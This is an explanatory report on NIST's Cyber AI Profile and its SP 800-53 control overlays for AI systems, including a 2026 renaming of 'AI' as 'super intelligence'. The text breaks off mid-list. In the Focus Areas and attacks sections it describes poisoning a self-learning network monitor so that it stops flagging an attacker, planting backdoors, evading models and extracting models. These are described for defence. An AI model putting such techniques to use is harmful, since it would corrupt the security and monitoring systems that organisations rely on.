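# NIST's Cyber AI Profile and SP 800-53 control overlays for securing AI systems

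## What are NIST's frameworks, profiles and control overlays?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement standards and technical guidance. It is not a regulator, and its documents are binding only where a law, a contract or another agency's rule makes them so, though many organisations follow them by choice. Since 2025 NIST has been adapting two of its established cybersecurity documents to artificial intelligence. The Cyber AI Profile is based on the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes an organisation should achieve. NIST is also developing a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) from SP 800-53, a catalog of specific safeguards.

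Both projects are about attackers and how to stop them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is wider in scope and also covers problems that involve no attacker, such as a lending model that treats some applicants unfairly. An organisation that uses AI may meet all of these documents at once and has to decide whether they require one programme of work or several. This decision is harder because NIST uses "framework", "profile" and "risk management" for different things in different places.

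Security specialists usually aim to protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see it. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Availability means that the people who need it can get it when they need it. AI systems can lose any of the three. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves) breaches confidentiality. Someone who slips false examples into the training data damages integrity, and someone who floods a chatbot with requests until it stops answering takes away availability. NIST has built its overlays around these three properties, according to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The odd title dates from October 2026 and is explained below.

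### The Cybersecurity Framework and its profiles

NIST published the first Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, after President Obama ordered a framework for power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. The current version, CSF 2.0, came out in February 2024 and is for organisations of any size or sector. Its core is a list of outcomes at three levels. Six Functions cover all cybersecurity work, 22 Categories divide the Functions by subject, and 106 Subcategories state the individual outcomes.

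| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets strategy, roles, policy and oversight, including for suppliers | 6 | 31 |
| Identify | Works out what it owns and what could go wrong | 3 | 21 |
| Protect | Puts safeguards in place | 5 | 22 |
| Detect | Watches for attacks and analyses what it finds | 2 | 11 |
| Respond | Deals with an incident | 4 | 13 |
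| Recover | Restores what the incident damaged | 2 | 8 |

Each Subcategory has a code. In GV.RM-02, "GV" stands for Govern, "RM" for the Category on risk management strategy, and "02" for an outcome within that Category. The outcome is that the organisation has written down how much risk it is willing to take, told the relevant people, and kept the statement current. CSF 2.0 lets the organisation decide how to achieve this. A bank might use a long policy that its board approves every year, while a ten-person firm might use a page that the owner writes.

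Profiles let organisations set priorities among the outcomes, since not every outcome matters equally to each of them. A company can record the outcomes it achieves today in a Current Profile and those it wants to achieve in a Target Profile, then plan how to close the gap. A Community Profile does part of this work for many organisations together. It adds guidance to the shared outcomes for a particular sector or technology, covering which outcomes to prioritise, what to watch for under each, and where to find more detail. NIST had already produced Community Profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications when it released the AI draft in December 2025.

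The Cyber AI Profile is unusual in that its community is defined by a technology. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers that technology in three Focus Areas: securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The last is relevant even to a company with no AI of its own, since criminals can use AI against it.

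### Controls, baselines and overlays

SP 800-53 is a more detailed catalog of security and privacy safeguards. NIST first published it in 2005, and the fifth revision, from 2020, contains roughly a thousand safeguards in 20 families, such as access control, incident response and physical protection. "SP" stands for Special Publication, the series in which NIST issues most of its security guidance.

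The basic unit is the control. A typical control, AC-06 (Least Privilege), requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. Many controls have control enhancements, which add to the basic requirement and carry a number in brackets. AC-06(07), for example, requires the organisation to review users' privileges periodically and remove those they no longer need. The catalog leaves the frequency of these reviews blank for the organisation to fill in, for example with "every 90 days" for system administrators. NIST calls such a blank an organization-defined parameter. An assessor can then check the dates in the review records against the chosen frequency.

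CSF 2.0 covers the same subject in outcome PR.AA-05, under which an organisation sets out access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows the principle of least privilege. NIST's published mapping links this outcome to AC-06 and several other access controls. A manager can use PR.AA-05 as a goal and report on it, while an engineer can use AC-06 and its enhancements to decide what to configure, including which accounts may run administrative commands over a network. No single control is enough to achieve the outcome, and an organisation could achieve it with safeguards from another catalog.

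A thousand safeguards are too many for most systems, so NIST provides a way to choose among them, starting from the damage a failure would do. Under FIPS 199, a 2004 federal standard, an agency rates the potential impact of losing each of the three security properties. The rating is low if the adverse effect on individuals or the agency's work or assets would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

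Take a government office that uses a machine-learning model to sort benefit claims by urgency. The claims hold medical and financial details, so a leak would do serious harm. Tampering with the rankings would delay payments to people who need them. If the model went down for two days, though, staff could sort the claims by hand. The office might write the result like this:

{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

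A companion standard, FIPS 200, then sets the system's overall level at the highest of the three ratings, which here is moderate. The rule is deliberately cautious, so one high rating makes the system high-impact even if the other two are low.

A system's impact level determines its baseline, the set of controls it starts with. NIST lists three security baselines and a separate privacy baseline in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. In the 2020 edition, the low baseline contains 149 controls and enhancements, the moderate one 287 and the high one 370. AC-06, the least privilege control, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so if the benefits office had rated its system low, its starting set would not have included least privilege.

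The office then tailors the baseline, adjusting it to fit its actual system. It fills in the organization-defined parameters and marks the controls that somebody else provides, such as the locks and guards at its cloud company's data centre. It can drop a control for a technology it does not have, substitute an equivalent safeguard where the standard one will not work, and add controls for threats that the baseline does not address. It has to write down its reasons for these decisions.

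An overlay is a set of controls tailored once for many organisations to use. Its author selects controls for a particular technology or situation, usually building on a baseline, adjusts them, and explains how to apply them there. For example, one ordinary control locks a computer's screen after a period of inactivity. In a plant control room, that could keep an operator from acting in an emergency, so NIST's overlay for industrial equipment, in its guide SP 800-82, suggests alternatives such as relying on physical security around the console.

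AI poses similar problems. NIST wrote the moderate baseline for federal information systems in general, so the benefits office would have to decide for itself what least privilege means for a model that can query a claims database, or who should be able to change the training data. COSAiS is NIST's attempt to answer these questions in advance for five kinds of AI use, from a chatbot assistant to a group of agents working together.

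All of this is part of NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF), described in SP 800-37. The RMF has seven steps: prepare, categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess whether they work, authorize the system, and monitor it. FIPS 199 is used in the categorize step, and baselines, tailoring and overlays are used in the select step. In the authorize step, a senior official reviews the remaining risk and decides whether the system may operate. That official is personally responsible for the decision, which gives the control documents practical force inside government.

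### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) serves a different purpose from the similarly named Risk Management Framework. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It is voluntary, has no impact levels or baselines, and does not require an official's sign-off. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise it.

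The AI RMF has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibility and sets policy. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, and under Manage it decides what to do about them, which can include not deploying the system. Like CSF 2.0, the AI RMF divides its functions into categories and subcategories that state outcomes, with 72 subcategories in total. Both documents have a function called Govern, but its contents differ between them.

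The larger difference is in what counts as a risk. The AI RMF covers harm to people, organisations and wider systems such as the economy or the natural environment, and it describes the aim as trustworthiness. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It should be safe, valid and reliable, fair (which includes managing harmful bias), secure and resilient, protective of privacy, explainable and interpretable, and accountable and transparent. Security in the sense of confidentiality, integrity and availability falls under only one of these, "secure and resilient".

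The benefits office could implement the entire moderate baseline, pass its assessment and keep every attacker out, and its model could still push older people's claims down the queue because it learned from the decisions of past caseworkers who did the same. The system would be working from a security standpoint, but under the AI RMF the office would have a problem with fairness, and probably with validity too, since the model would not be ranking claims by urgency as intended. Conversely, passing every fairness test last month gives no assurance about a model today if somebody has since tampered with its training data, so security is a condition for relying on the other AI RMF characteristics as well as being one of them.

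The AI RMF also has profiles, which apply its functions to a particular use, such as hiring, or to a technology that many sectors share. NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is the second kind. The Cyber AI Profile takes its structure from CSF 2.0, so it is not an AI RMF profile, but NIST plans to link it to the AI RMF and other resources.

### From concept paper to renaming

NIST's cybersecurity staff have run the two security projects in parallel. The Cyber AI Profile belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that works closely with industry. The December 2025 draft has nine authors, two from NIST and seven from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. NIST reported that more than 6,500 people had joined the project's mailing and discussion group by the time the draft appeared.

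| Date | Cyber AI Profile | COSAiS |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Concept paper | |
| April 2025 | First workshop | |
| August 14, 2025 | | Concept paper |
| December 16, 2025 | Preliminary draft (NIST IR 8596), open for comment until January 30, 2026 | |
| January 8, 2026 | | Annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI |
| January 14, 2026 | Second workshop | Discussed at the same workshop |
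| April 28, May 5 and May 12, 2026 | Online working sessions | |
| August 2026 | Workshop reports | |
| October 20, 2026 | | Project renamed COSIS |

Neither project has produced a finished document, and NIST expects to change both current texts. The profile is a preliminary draft, one stage before the "initial public draft" that NIST said in December 2025 it planned to release during 2026. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offers the December 2025 text. The overlays are less far along. The January annotated outline is a working sketch for discussion and covers only one of the five planned uses. NIST asked for comments on it by February 13, 2026, to consider for a first public draft.

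### Why "AI" became "SI"

The new project names come from Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. It directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations, contracts, grants and published documents keep their wording unless someone amends them separately, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

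The order changes the term from AI to SI but keeps the existing legal definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which is roughly a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. The new term is easy to misread because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In a NIST title, it covers any system that meets the legal definition, including the benefits office's claim-sorting model or a spam filter.

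On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The project's purpose is the same, and NIST said that "previously issued documents and publications have not been altered." NIST also changed the title of the Profile's project page to Cyber SI Profile, but the draft on that page keeps its original name.

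NIST's website now mixes "AI" and "SI". It lists the working sessions of April and May 2026 as sessions on the Cyber SI Profile, although that name did not come into use until months later. The overlay page offers a download about "Predictive AI" and, a few lines below, describes the same use case as "Predictive SI". Giella also found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. Cyber AI Profile and COSAiS remain the more useful names for finding or citing the documents, because they appear on the published texts.

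The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of super intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The 60 days ended on November 28. No draft appears to have become public by December 6, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the current one. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to submit the language, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, and he could do that without publishing it.

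Wiley Rein expects the proposed changes to reach the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. A definition limited to the most capable models could exclude ordinary systems, such as the claim sorter, from the term that NIST now has to use. Only Congress can change the statute, and some members already resist the change. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said in early December that from next year Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, only for language models at or close to actual superintelligence.

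## How does the Cyber AI Profile work, and what is NIST changing after review?

NIST's Cyber AI Profile lists what an organisation should consider about AI under each of the 106 outcomes in CSF 2.0. The December 2025 draft also rates how urgent each outcome is. Reviewers made more than 1,400 comments, and in April 2026 NIST said in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) that it would prefer to drop the ratings.

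The draft Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, so it concentrates on what AI changes. It deliberately leaves AI undefined. Its examples include chatbots and agents (AI systems that can take actions, such as running code, with little supervision), as well as search engines, scheduling software and expert systems. The draft covers the benefits office's claim sorter whether the office built the model or bought it.

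### The three Focus Areas

Secure covers attacks on an organisation's own AI, including its models, training data, suppliers, and the other systems it relies on. Megas and colleagues consider AI harder to protect than most software because its behaviour depends on context and is difficult to predict. Some weaknesses are also part of the model or its training data, so an ordinary software patch may not remove them.

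Defend covers the use of AI for security work. Security teams often receive more alerts than they can read, and AI can sort them, pick out the serious ones and suggest a response. It can also draft incident reports or work out which systems to restore first. Some teams are trying out groups of AI agents that look for attacks, respond to them and check one another's work. Defend also covers the risks of relying on such tools, such as a model presenting false information as fact.

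Thwart is about attackers who use AI. The draft gives three main examples:

- Attackers can write convincing fraudulent emails, or imitate a colleague's voice or face.
- They can generate malicious software in forms that antivirus tools do not recognise.
- They can use agents to carry out several stages of an attack, from mapping a network to stealing passwords and collecting data.

These attacks differ from older ones in their speed and scale, in how little effort they take, and in how readily they adapt.

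Each Focus Area supports the other two. Defend depends on Secure because a defensive model is an AI system that attackers can target. Megas and colleagues describe a model that watches a network and keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker repeatedly sets off its alarm without disturbing anything. The model gradually learns that this behaviour produces false alarms and stops reporting it, so the attacker can use it later without being detected. To prevent this, the organisation can stop the model from learning while it is in use, or check the data it learns from.

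Defend helps Secure in return, because AI detection tools can monitor the organisation's other AI systems. Thwart builds on both, since ordinary safeguards under Secure are the first obstacle for an attacker who uses AI, and defensive AI can help a security team keep pace with the attacker. The team can then use what it learns about attackers' methods under Thwart to help decide which systems to strengthen and what its detection tools should look for.

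### How to read the tables

The draft has one table for each CSF Function, with a row for every Subcategory. These tables take up about 70 of its 98 pages. The first column gives the CSF outcome in its original wording. The second, headed "General Considerations", gives points about AI that apply to more than one Focus Area and lists SP 800-53 controls. NIST copied those lists from its existing mapping between the two documents, so they are the same controls it would list for a system with no AI. NIST is adapting the controls themselves through COSAiS.

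The other three columns are for Secure, Defend and Thwart. Each starts with a proposed priority:

| Rating | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Among the most critical outcomes for the Focus Area; address these first, as resources allow |
| 2 | Moderate | Address these next |
| 3 | Foundational | Generally important, but possibly less urgent |

"Foundational" is a confusing name for the last group because foundations normally come first. Megas and colleagues warn that a rating of 3 does not mean low priority and that organisations should consider every outcome. The ratings also don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve.

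The draft contains no scoring method. Megas and colleagues call the rating process "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field, expert judgment or both. They expect organisations to adjust the ratings to their circumstances.

The sample considerations below the rating are short pieces of advice or explanation. Defend also has sample opportunities, which suggest how AI could help achieve the outcome. For example, PR.AT-02 covers training specialists, and AI can create realistic attack simulations for them to practise on. Many rows have no opportunity because NIST does not expect AI to help with every outcome.

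Each column ends with references for further reading. They include MITRE's ATLAS (a catalog of attacks on AI systems and defences against them) and guidance from the security non-profit OWASP. The AI RMF is missing because NIST is revising it. About 40 of Thwart's 106 entries contain a placeholder for future AI-specific references.

An organisation can work through the Cyber AI Profile one Focus Area at a time, or start with the outcomes rated 1. It can also use the tables to write a Target Profile or to tell a supplier what it expects.

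### Two rows in full

The table below condenses two rows of the draft. GV.RM-02 is the risk appetite outcome from the previous section, and DE.AE-03 comes from the Detect Function.

| Part of the row | GV.RM-02 | DE.AE-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The organisation sets, communicates and maintains statements of how much risk it will accept | The organisation correlates information from multiple sources |
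| General considerations | Reassess the tolerance for AI risk often, because threats and defences keep changing | None |
| SP 800-53 controls | PM-09 | AU-06, CA-07, PM-16, IR-04, IR-05, IR-08, SI-04 |
| Secure | 2. Add AI risks to the formal statements and update them regularly | 3. Standard cybersecurity practices apply |
| Defend | 2. The same advice as under Secure | 1. Opportunities: AI can spot unusual patterns faster than people or other tools, and teams of agents can monitor networks. Consideration: combining several logs improves AI detection |
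| Thwart | 1. New recommendations on risk tolerance may be needed as AI-enabled attacks emerge | 2. Standard cybersecurity practices apply |

Megas and colleagues do not explain why they rated Thwart above the other two for GV.RM-02, but an example suggests a reason. Suppose the benefits office allows itself 30 days to patch a known flaw because it assumes attackers usually need about that long to exploit it. If AI lets them do it in a day, the office is taking far more risk than it agreed to, without changing anything. Risks from its own AI are easier to plan for, because the office chooses when to introduce a new model and can update its risk statement at the same time.

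DE.AE-03 is about combining separate pieces of evidence. A login at three in the morning, a large search of the claims database and a file sent to an unknown address may each look harmless, but together they suggest theft. Secure gets a 3 because the office can add the claim sorter's logs to the records it already compares. Defend gets a 1, apparently because AI is good at finding patterns across large amounts of data. Thwart's 2 is harder to explain. NIST says the considerations include the reason for every 1 or 2, but here they contain only the stock phrase, which the draft misprints as "standard cybersecurity patches apply".

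The ratings within a row can differ because each measures how much the outcome matters to one Focus Area. Patching, covered by PR.PS-02, gets a 3 under Secure and Defend but a 1 under Thwart. An organisation patches AI software much as it patches any other software, but attackers with AI may find unpatched software faster. The benefits office probably has one patching team and one budget, but the draft does not explain which of the three ratings should determine the team's funding.

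### What the ratings add up to

Across the six tables there are 318 ratings, three for each outcome. They divide as follows:

| Focus Area | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| Defend | 28 | 43 | 35 |
| Thwart | 24 | 44 | 38 |

Six outcomes get a 1 in all three Focus Areas. They are finding vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01), identifying threats (ID.RA-03), estimating the likelihood and impact of attacks (ID.RA-04), training staff (PR.AT-01), keeping logs (PR.PS-04) and establishing the cause of an incident (RS.AN-03). These are a reasonable place for an organisation to start.

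Beyond that shortlist, the ratings narrow the work less than they appear to in the table. An organisation interested only in Secure would start with 23 outcomes, but one that needs all three Focus Areas would start with 48, nearly half of the CSF, because the outcomes rated 1 differ between areas.

The 1s are also spread unevenly across the Functions. Thwart has 24, of which 15 are in Identify and Protect and only three are in Govern, which has 31 outcomes. Defend has eight in Govern, partly because NIST sees AI as useful for summarising regulations and checking compliance. Recover has only one 1 across all three Focus Areas. It is in Defend, for choosing and carrying out recovery actions.

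### What participants and commenters asked for

NIST had gathered opinions for most of a year before it released the draft. After the concept paper of February 2025, commenters said that data was both the most valuable and the weakest part of an AI system (NIST, 2025). They wanted practical guidance, training and tools, and they wanted NIST to distinguish attacks that AI improves from attacks built around AI.

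Participants at the April 2025 workshop agreed that the CSF was the right starting point, according to NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*. They wanted guidance that would work for organisations of different sizes and reduce the overlap between frameworks. They also asked for human oversight of defensive AI, clearer information about where models and data come from, and measurable tests of whether AI tools perform as expected. Megas, Patrick and Snyder published the full record, *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (NIST IR 8578), in August 2026, eight months after the draft profile that the workshop had helped to shape.

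Several of these suggestions appear in the draft. Participants proposed a software bill of materials for AI, a list of a system's components and their origins, and NIST recommends one under GV.SC-02. They also discussed restoring an earlier version of a model after someone tampers with it, which NIST advises under ID.IM-04, on incident planning.

NIST spread data governance across the existing rows rather than adopting a proposal for a separate Focus Area. Under ID.AM-07, for example, an organisation records where its training data came from and how it has altered that data, since an unexplained change may be a sign of tampering. NIST has a separate project on a Data Governance and Management Profile.

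In August and September 2025 NIST held three online sessions, one on each Focus Area, to identify priorities for the draft. It presented the draft at a second workshop in January 2026. Participants supported the project but wanted more on agents, which they thought might need special treatment in all three Focus Areas. They also asked NIST for worked examples, help with testing AI systems, and a consistent vocabulary across industries. Smaller organisations, and those struggling to keep up with AI, needed practical resources as well as high-level advice. It remained unclear who should be accountable for AI security.

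Participants also asked that the guidance not be too specific, because technology changes quickly and detailed advice would soon be out of date. This request is difficult to combine with the others. An example built around one kind of agent may help a small company this year and mislead it two years later. NIST could keep the Profile general and publish the examples separately, so that it could update them more often.

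*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST IR 8607, also in August, records the January meeting. Its main themes include governance, vocabulary, the stability of the Profile, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, and opportunities for AI-enabled defence.

The total of more than 1,400 comments includes both the January workshop and the written consultation. It counts individual comments, and one submission could contain many because NIST gave reviewers a template for commenting on specific passages.

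### Should NIST rank the outcomes?

Many reviewers found the ratings unclear. Some asked for different names or an extra level. Others wanted to know how NIST had chosen the ratings, or what to do when the same outcome had different ones in different Focus Areas. In April 2026 NIST put forward four options:

- keep the three levels, define them better and apply them consistently;
- add a fourth level for work that should come before everything else;
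- replace the priorities with a scale showing how much AI changes the usual cybersecurity considerations: minimal, significant or substantial;
- remove the priorities and leave each organisation to set its own, using the considerations, opportunities and references.

NIST prefers to remove the priority ratings, mainly because a wide range of organisations will use the Profile. A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently and follow different rules, so a single set of priorities may not suit any of them. But the draft already lets organisations change the ratings, so keeping them would give a small firm without a security specialist a starting point and do little harm to a hospital that overrules them.

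A better reason is that many organisations will use the Profile alongside another one written for their sector. The two could give the same outcome different priorities, perhaps on different scales. Each organisation would then have to reconcile them itself, and companies in the same industry might reach different answers. That would weaken the common language that profiles are supposed to provide. NIST could publish advice on combining the ratings, but the advice would have to work with every other profile's rating system.

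NIST also argues that priorities would quickly become outdated, because what is urgent for AI today may soon be routine. This fits the January participants' wish for a lasting document. But the same argument applies to the written considerations, which are harder to revise than numerical priorities.

The draft supports NIST's concern about budgets. Managers may use the Profile to justify spending, and could find it hard to defend spending on an outcome with the lowest rating, 3, even if it is essential. Under Secure, the outcomes rated 3 include checking the identity of users, services and hardware (PR.AA-03) and protecting data as it travels across a network (PR.DS-02). No AI system is secure without these, but they appear to have a 3 because AI does not change how an organisation should do them.

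The same pattern appears in most of the tables. The Secure and Thwart Focus Areas have 88 ratings of 3 in total, and 85 of those come with the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". In these two Focus Areas, a 3 nearly always means that NIST had no AI-specific advice for that outcome, and it often isn't a judgment of the outcome's importance.

Another problem with Defend is that its ratings may reflect either the risks of using AI or the benefits. DE.AE-03 seems to have received its 1 because of the benefits. An organisation could reasonably treat improving its log analysis as less urgent than fixing a serious weakness in one of its systems, but both would be rated 1. NIST says that if it kept the priorities, it would have to base them on the considerations alone, for consistency with the other Focus Areas. NIST would then need to review Defend's ratings, which is a reason to correct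 the scale but not necessarily to abolish it.

NIST also notes that priorities are optional in Community Profiles. It has published profiles without them for satellite networks and for positioning, navigation and timing services. These examples show that a profile can work without priorities, but not whether a small organisation new to AI would be better off without them.

Helping organisations to prioritise was one of the project's original aims. After the first workshop, NIST wrote that the Profile would enable them to "effectively prioritize AI actions and investments", and it held the summer 2025 sessions partly for that purpose. Removing the ratings would therefore abandon a form of help that NIST had promised, although its published account of the first workshop does not record participants asking for numerical ratings. They asked for practical guidance that suited organisations of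 different sizes.

The considerations cannot fully replace the ratings. Under PR.DS-11, on backups, Secure and Defend have identical advice about keeping tested copies of models and training data, but Secure is rated 2 and Defend 3. Removing the ratings would lose this distinction if NIST intended it. Otherwise, the mismatch is another sign that NIST did not apply the scale consistently.

NIST has a good case against the present ratings but a weaker one against any ranking. A scale of how much AI changes each outcome would make explicit what most of the 3s already mean. It would also help a small organisation find which parts of its programme need the most attention, without setting the same priorities for a hospital and a shop. The scale would still need updating as AI develops, and NIST would have to explain how it chose the levels. The essay lists this option but gives no specific reason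 for rejecting it.

### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

The phrase appears in about 150 of the 318 Focus Area entries, including roughly seven in ten of those under Thwart. NIST uses the phrase where it found no AI-specific considerations and believes an organisation's existing programme is sufficient. Its example is encryption. A model's weights are a file, which an organisation can encrypt in storage like any other.

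Commenters objected that "standard" means different things to different organisations. A medical device company might take it to include the safety and quality rules that its regulator enforces. Some also worried that repeating the phrase so often would lead readers to overlook the places where AI does need something new. Their examples included the theft of model weights and attacks through prompts, the instructions people give a model. One suggestion was to agree minimum standards for areas such as agents' privileges, activity records and tests after recovery.

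NIST would prefer to write "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This wording is clearer because it describes what NIST looked for and did not find, without assuming that everyone shares the same standard practices. It also avoids a blank cell, which a reader could mistake for an omission, and follows the principle, which participants have supported throughout, that the Profile should build on existing cybersecurity work.

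NIST's proposed definition of the new phrase is less careful. Under it, an existing programme would still be sufficient for AI systems, within the limits of acceptable risk. That does not follow from having identified nothing specific to AI. Under an alternative definition in the same essay, organisations should still make sure that their safeguards cover AI components, the systems connected to them, and what the AI produces or does. This reminder would be useful to a company whose password policy is adequate but has never been applied to its AI agents.

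New wording for the standard phrase will also not fix some rows unless NIST edits those rows too. In GV.SC-02, on the responsibilities of suppliers and partners, NIST uses the phrase under all three Focus Areas, but in the general column it recommends a software bill of materials for AI. In PR.AA-02, on tying identities to credentials, it uses the phrase under Secure, but in the general column it advises organisations to use cryptographic signatures to confirm an agent's identity. If NIST only replaced the phrase, these rows would contain a statement that it had identified nothing specific to AI, next to advice that is plainly specific to AI.

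### Agents, zero trust and usability

NIST discussed the ratings and the standard phrase at an online session on April 28, 2026. Its May 5 session was about agents and zero trust, a security approach that checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside the network. NIST planned to present ways to make both subjects more visible in the Profile, according to *NIST NCCoE Cyber AI Profile Virtual Working Session Series*, a notice from NTIA, another Commerce Department agency.

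The draft already has a good deal of advice on agents, but a reader has to collect it from several tables:

- PR.AA-01: give each AI system its own identity, so that staff can trace what it did.
- PR.AA-05: allow agents only the permissions they need for their role.
- PR.PS-05: restrict, isolate or forbid agents' ability to run code of their choosing.
- GV.RR-02: make a person responsible for an AI system's actions.
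- ID.RA-06: decide in advance when to switch off a defensive system's autonomy.

Collecting this advice in one place would help anyone deploying an agent, even if NIST added nothing new. Zero trust needs more work, as the draft mentions it only a few times. Under PR.IR-01, for example, NIST recommends it as an extra layer of protection against attackers who use AI to get into a network.

The May 12 session was about usability, and NIST planned to discuss formats for people in different roles. In the current format, a manager interested only in Secure also has to page through material on Defend and Thwart. January's participants had asked for a workbook they could filter, more links, and a version that software could read. With a filter, the benefits office could see only the advice on protecting its claim sorter. A security company could load the software-readable version into its own tools.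 Each organisation could also add a column to the workbook for its own priorities, which would make the loss of the ratings easier to manage.

### Where the draft stands in December 2026

In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page had neither an initial public draft nor a second preliminary draft, and NIST does not appear to have published either. The proposals from April are therefore still preferences, and the Profile available today still has the original ratings and phrase. An organisation that uses those ratings should write down its own reasons for each priority, so that its plan still makes sense if the next version has no numbers.

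## How does NIST turn attacks on AI into an overlay of security controls?

In COSAiS, its overlay project, NIST starts from known attacks on machine learning, looks for SP 800-53 controls that could prevent or limit each one, and explains how to apply those controls to AI. So far it has worked through only 11 controls and enhancements, all in the annotated outline of January 2026. It kept the wording of all 11 and mostly added advice, but six would be new to an organisation that follows the moderate baseline.

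### Five uses of AI, four overlays

The overlay project came out of feedback at the first Cyber AI Profile workshop, which persuaded NIST to write guidelines focused on implementation, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. NIST (2025) proposed five use cases in its August concept paper. By January 2026, it planned to cover them in four overlays, plus an opening volume, Interagency Report (IR) 8605, on the method they share.

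| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Models that use past data to predict outcomes, for example in credit decisions | IR 8605A |
| Generative AI | Assistants that produce text, images or other content | IR 8605B |
| AI developers | Security controls for organisations that build AI | IR 8605C |
| Single agent | An AI system that plans and acts with limited supervision | IR 8605D |
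| Multiple agents | Several agents that coordinate their actions | IR 8605D |

The developer overlay will draw on different material from the rest. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* outlines a plan to link SP 800-53 controls to SP 800-218A, a guide to secure software development for generative AI, and to the draft AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The other overlays are for organisations that use AI, and an organisation that uses several kinds of AI can combine them. NIST does not require anyone to adopt an overlay, and organisations can use as much or as little of one as they like.

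### The attacks

NIST takes the attacks for its overlay from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy by its own staff and outside researchers. The taxonomy gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning. It groups attacks on predictive AI by what the attacker damages (availability, integrity or privacy), with a further group for attacks through suppliers. Its index lists 15 specific attacks on predictive AI.

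In its annotated outline, NIST (2026) applies these attacks to two uses of predictive AI, recruitment and predictive maintenance. In predictive maintenance, a model uses sensor data to predict equipment failures and issues work orders automatically. The organisation then updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. The model can run on the organisation's own computers or a cloud provider's. A water company, for example, might use one to monitor the vibration of its pumps.

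Poisoning is an attack on a model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, for instance through malicious code from a supplier. The damage may be general or narrow. An attacker could feed the water company enough false repair records to make the model useless for every pump, or just enough to make it miss faults at one pumping station. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

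Regular retraining gives attackers more chances to do this, as in the draft Profile's example of a network monitor that keeps learning. Vassilev and colleagues cite research on the same weakness in software that detects cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators retrain the software because a plant's normal readings drift, and an attacker can exploit the retraining by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors. The water company's model learns from operating data, so it is exposed too.

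In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's inputs without changing the model. Someone with access to a pump's sensor could shift the readings slightly so that the model rates a worn bearing as healthy. Researchers have used evasion to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

Privacy attacks extract information from a model, often by sending it many queries. An attacker may work out whether a particular record was in the training data, reconstruct some of the records, or learn general facts about the data. In model extraction, the attacker tries to obtain the model itself, perhaps to copy it or to plan a better evasion attack. Most security specialists would call all of this confidentiality, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to call it privacy.

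Attacks on availability include poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy for all users. They also include energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs that take an unusually large amount of time or energy to process.

AI 100-2 leaves out conventional attacks, such as a break-in at the server that hosts a model, because existing cybersecurity taxonomies cover them. If NIST used AI 100-2 alone, it would have no controls to offer against a thief who copies the water company's model from a badly protected disk. NIST relies on the organisation's existing controls to prevent such thefts, so its assumption about those controls, discussed below, is very important.

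### From an attack to a control

At its January 2026 workshop NIST presented the method as four steps. In the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), they are:

1. Identify the use case.
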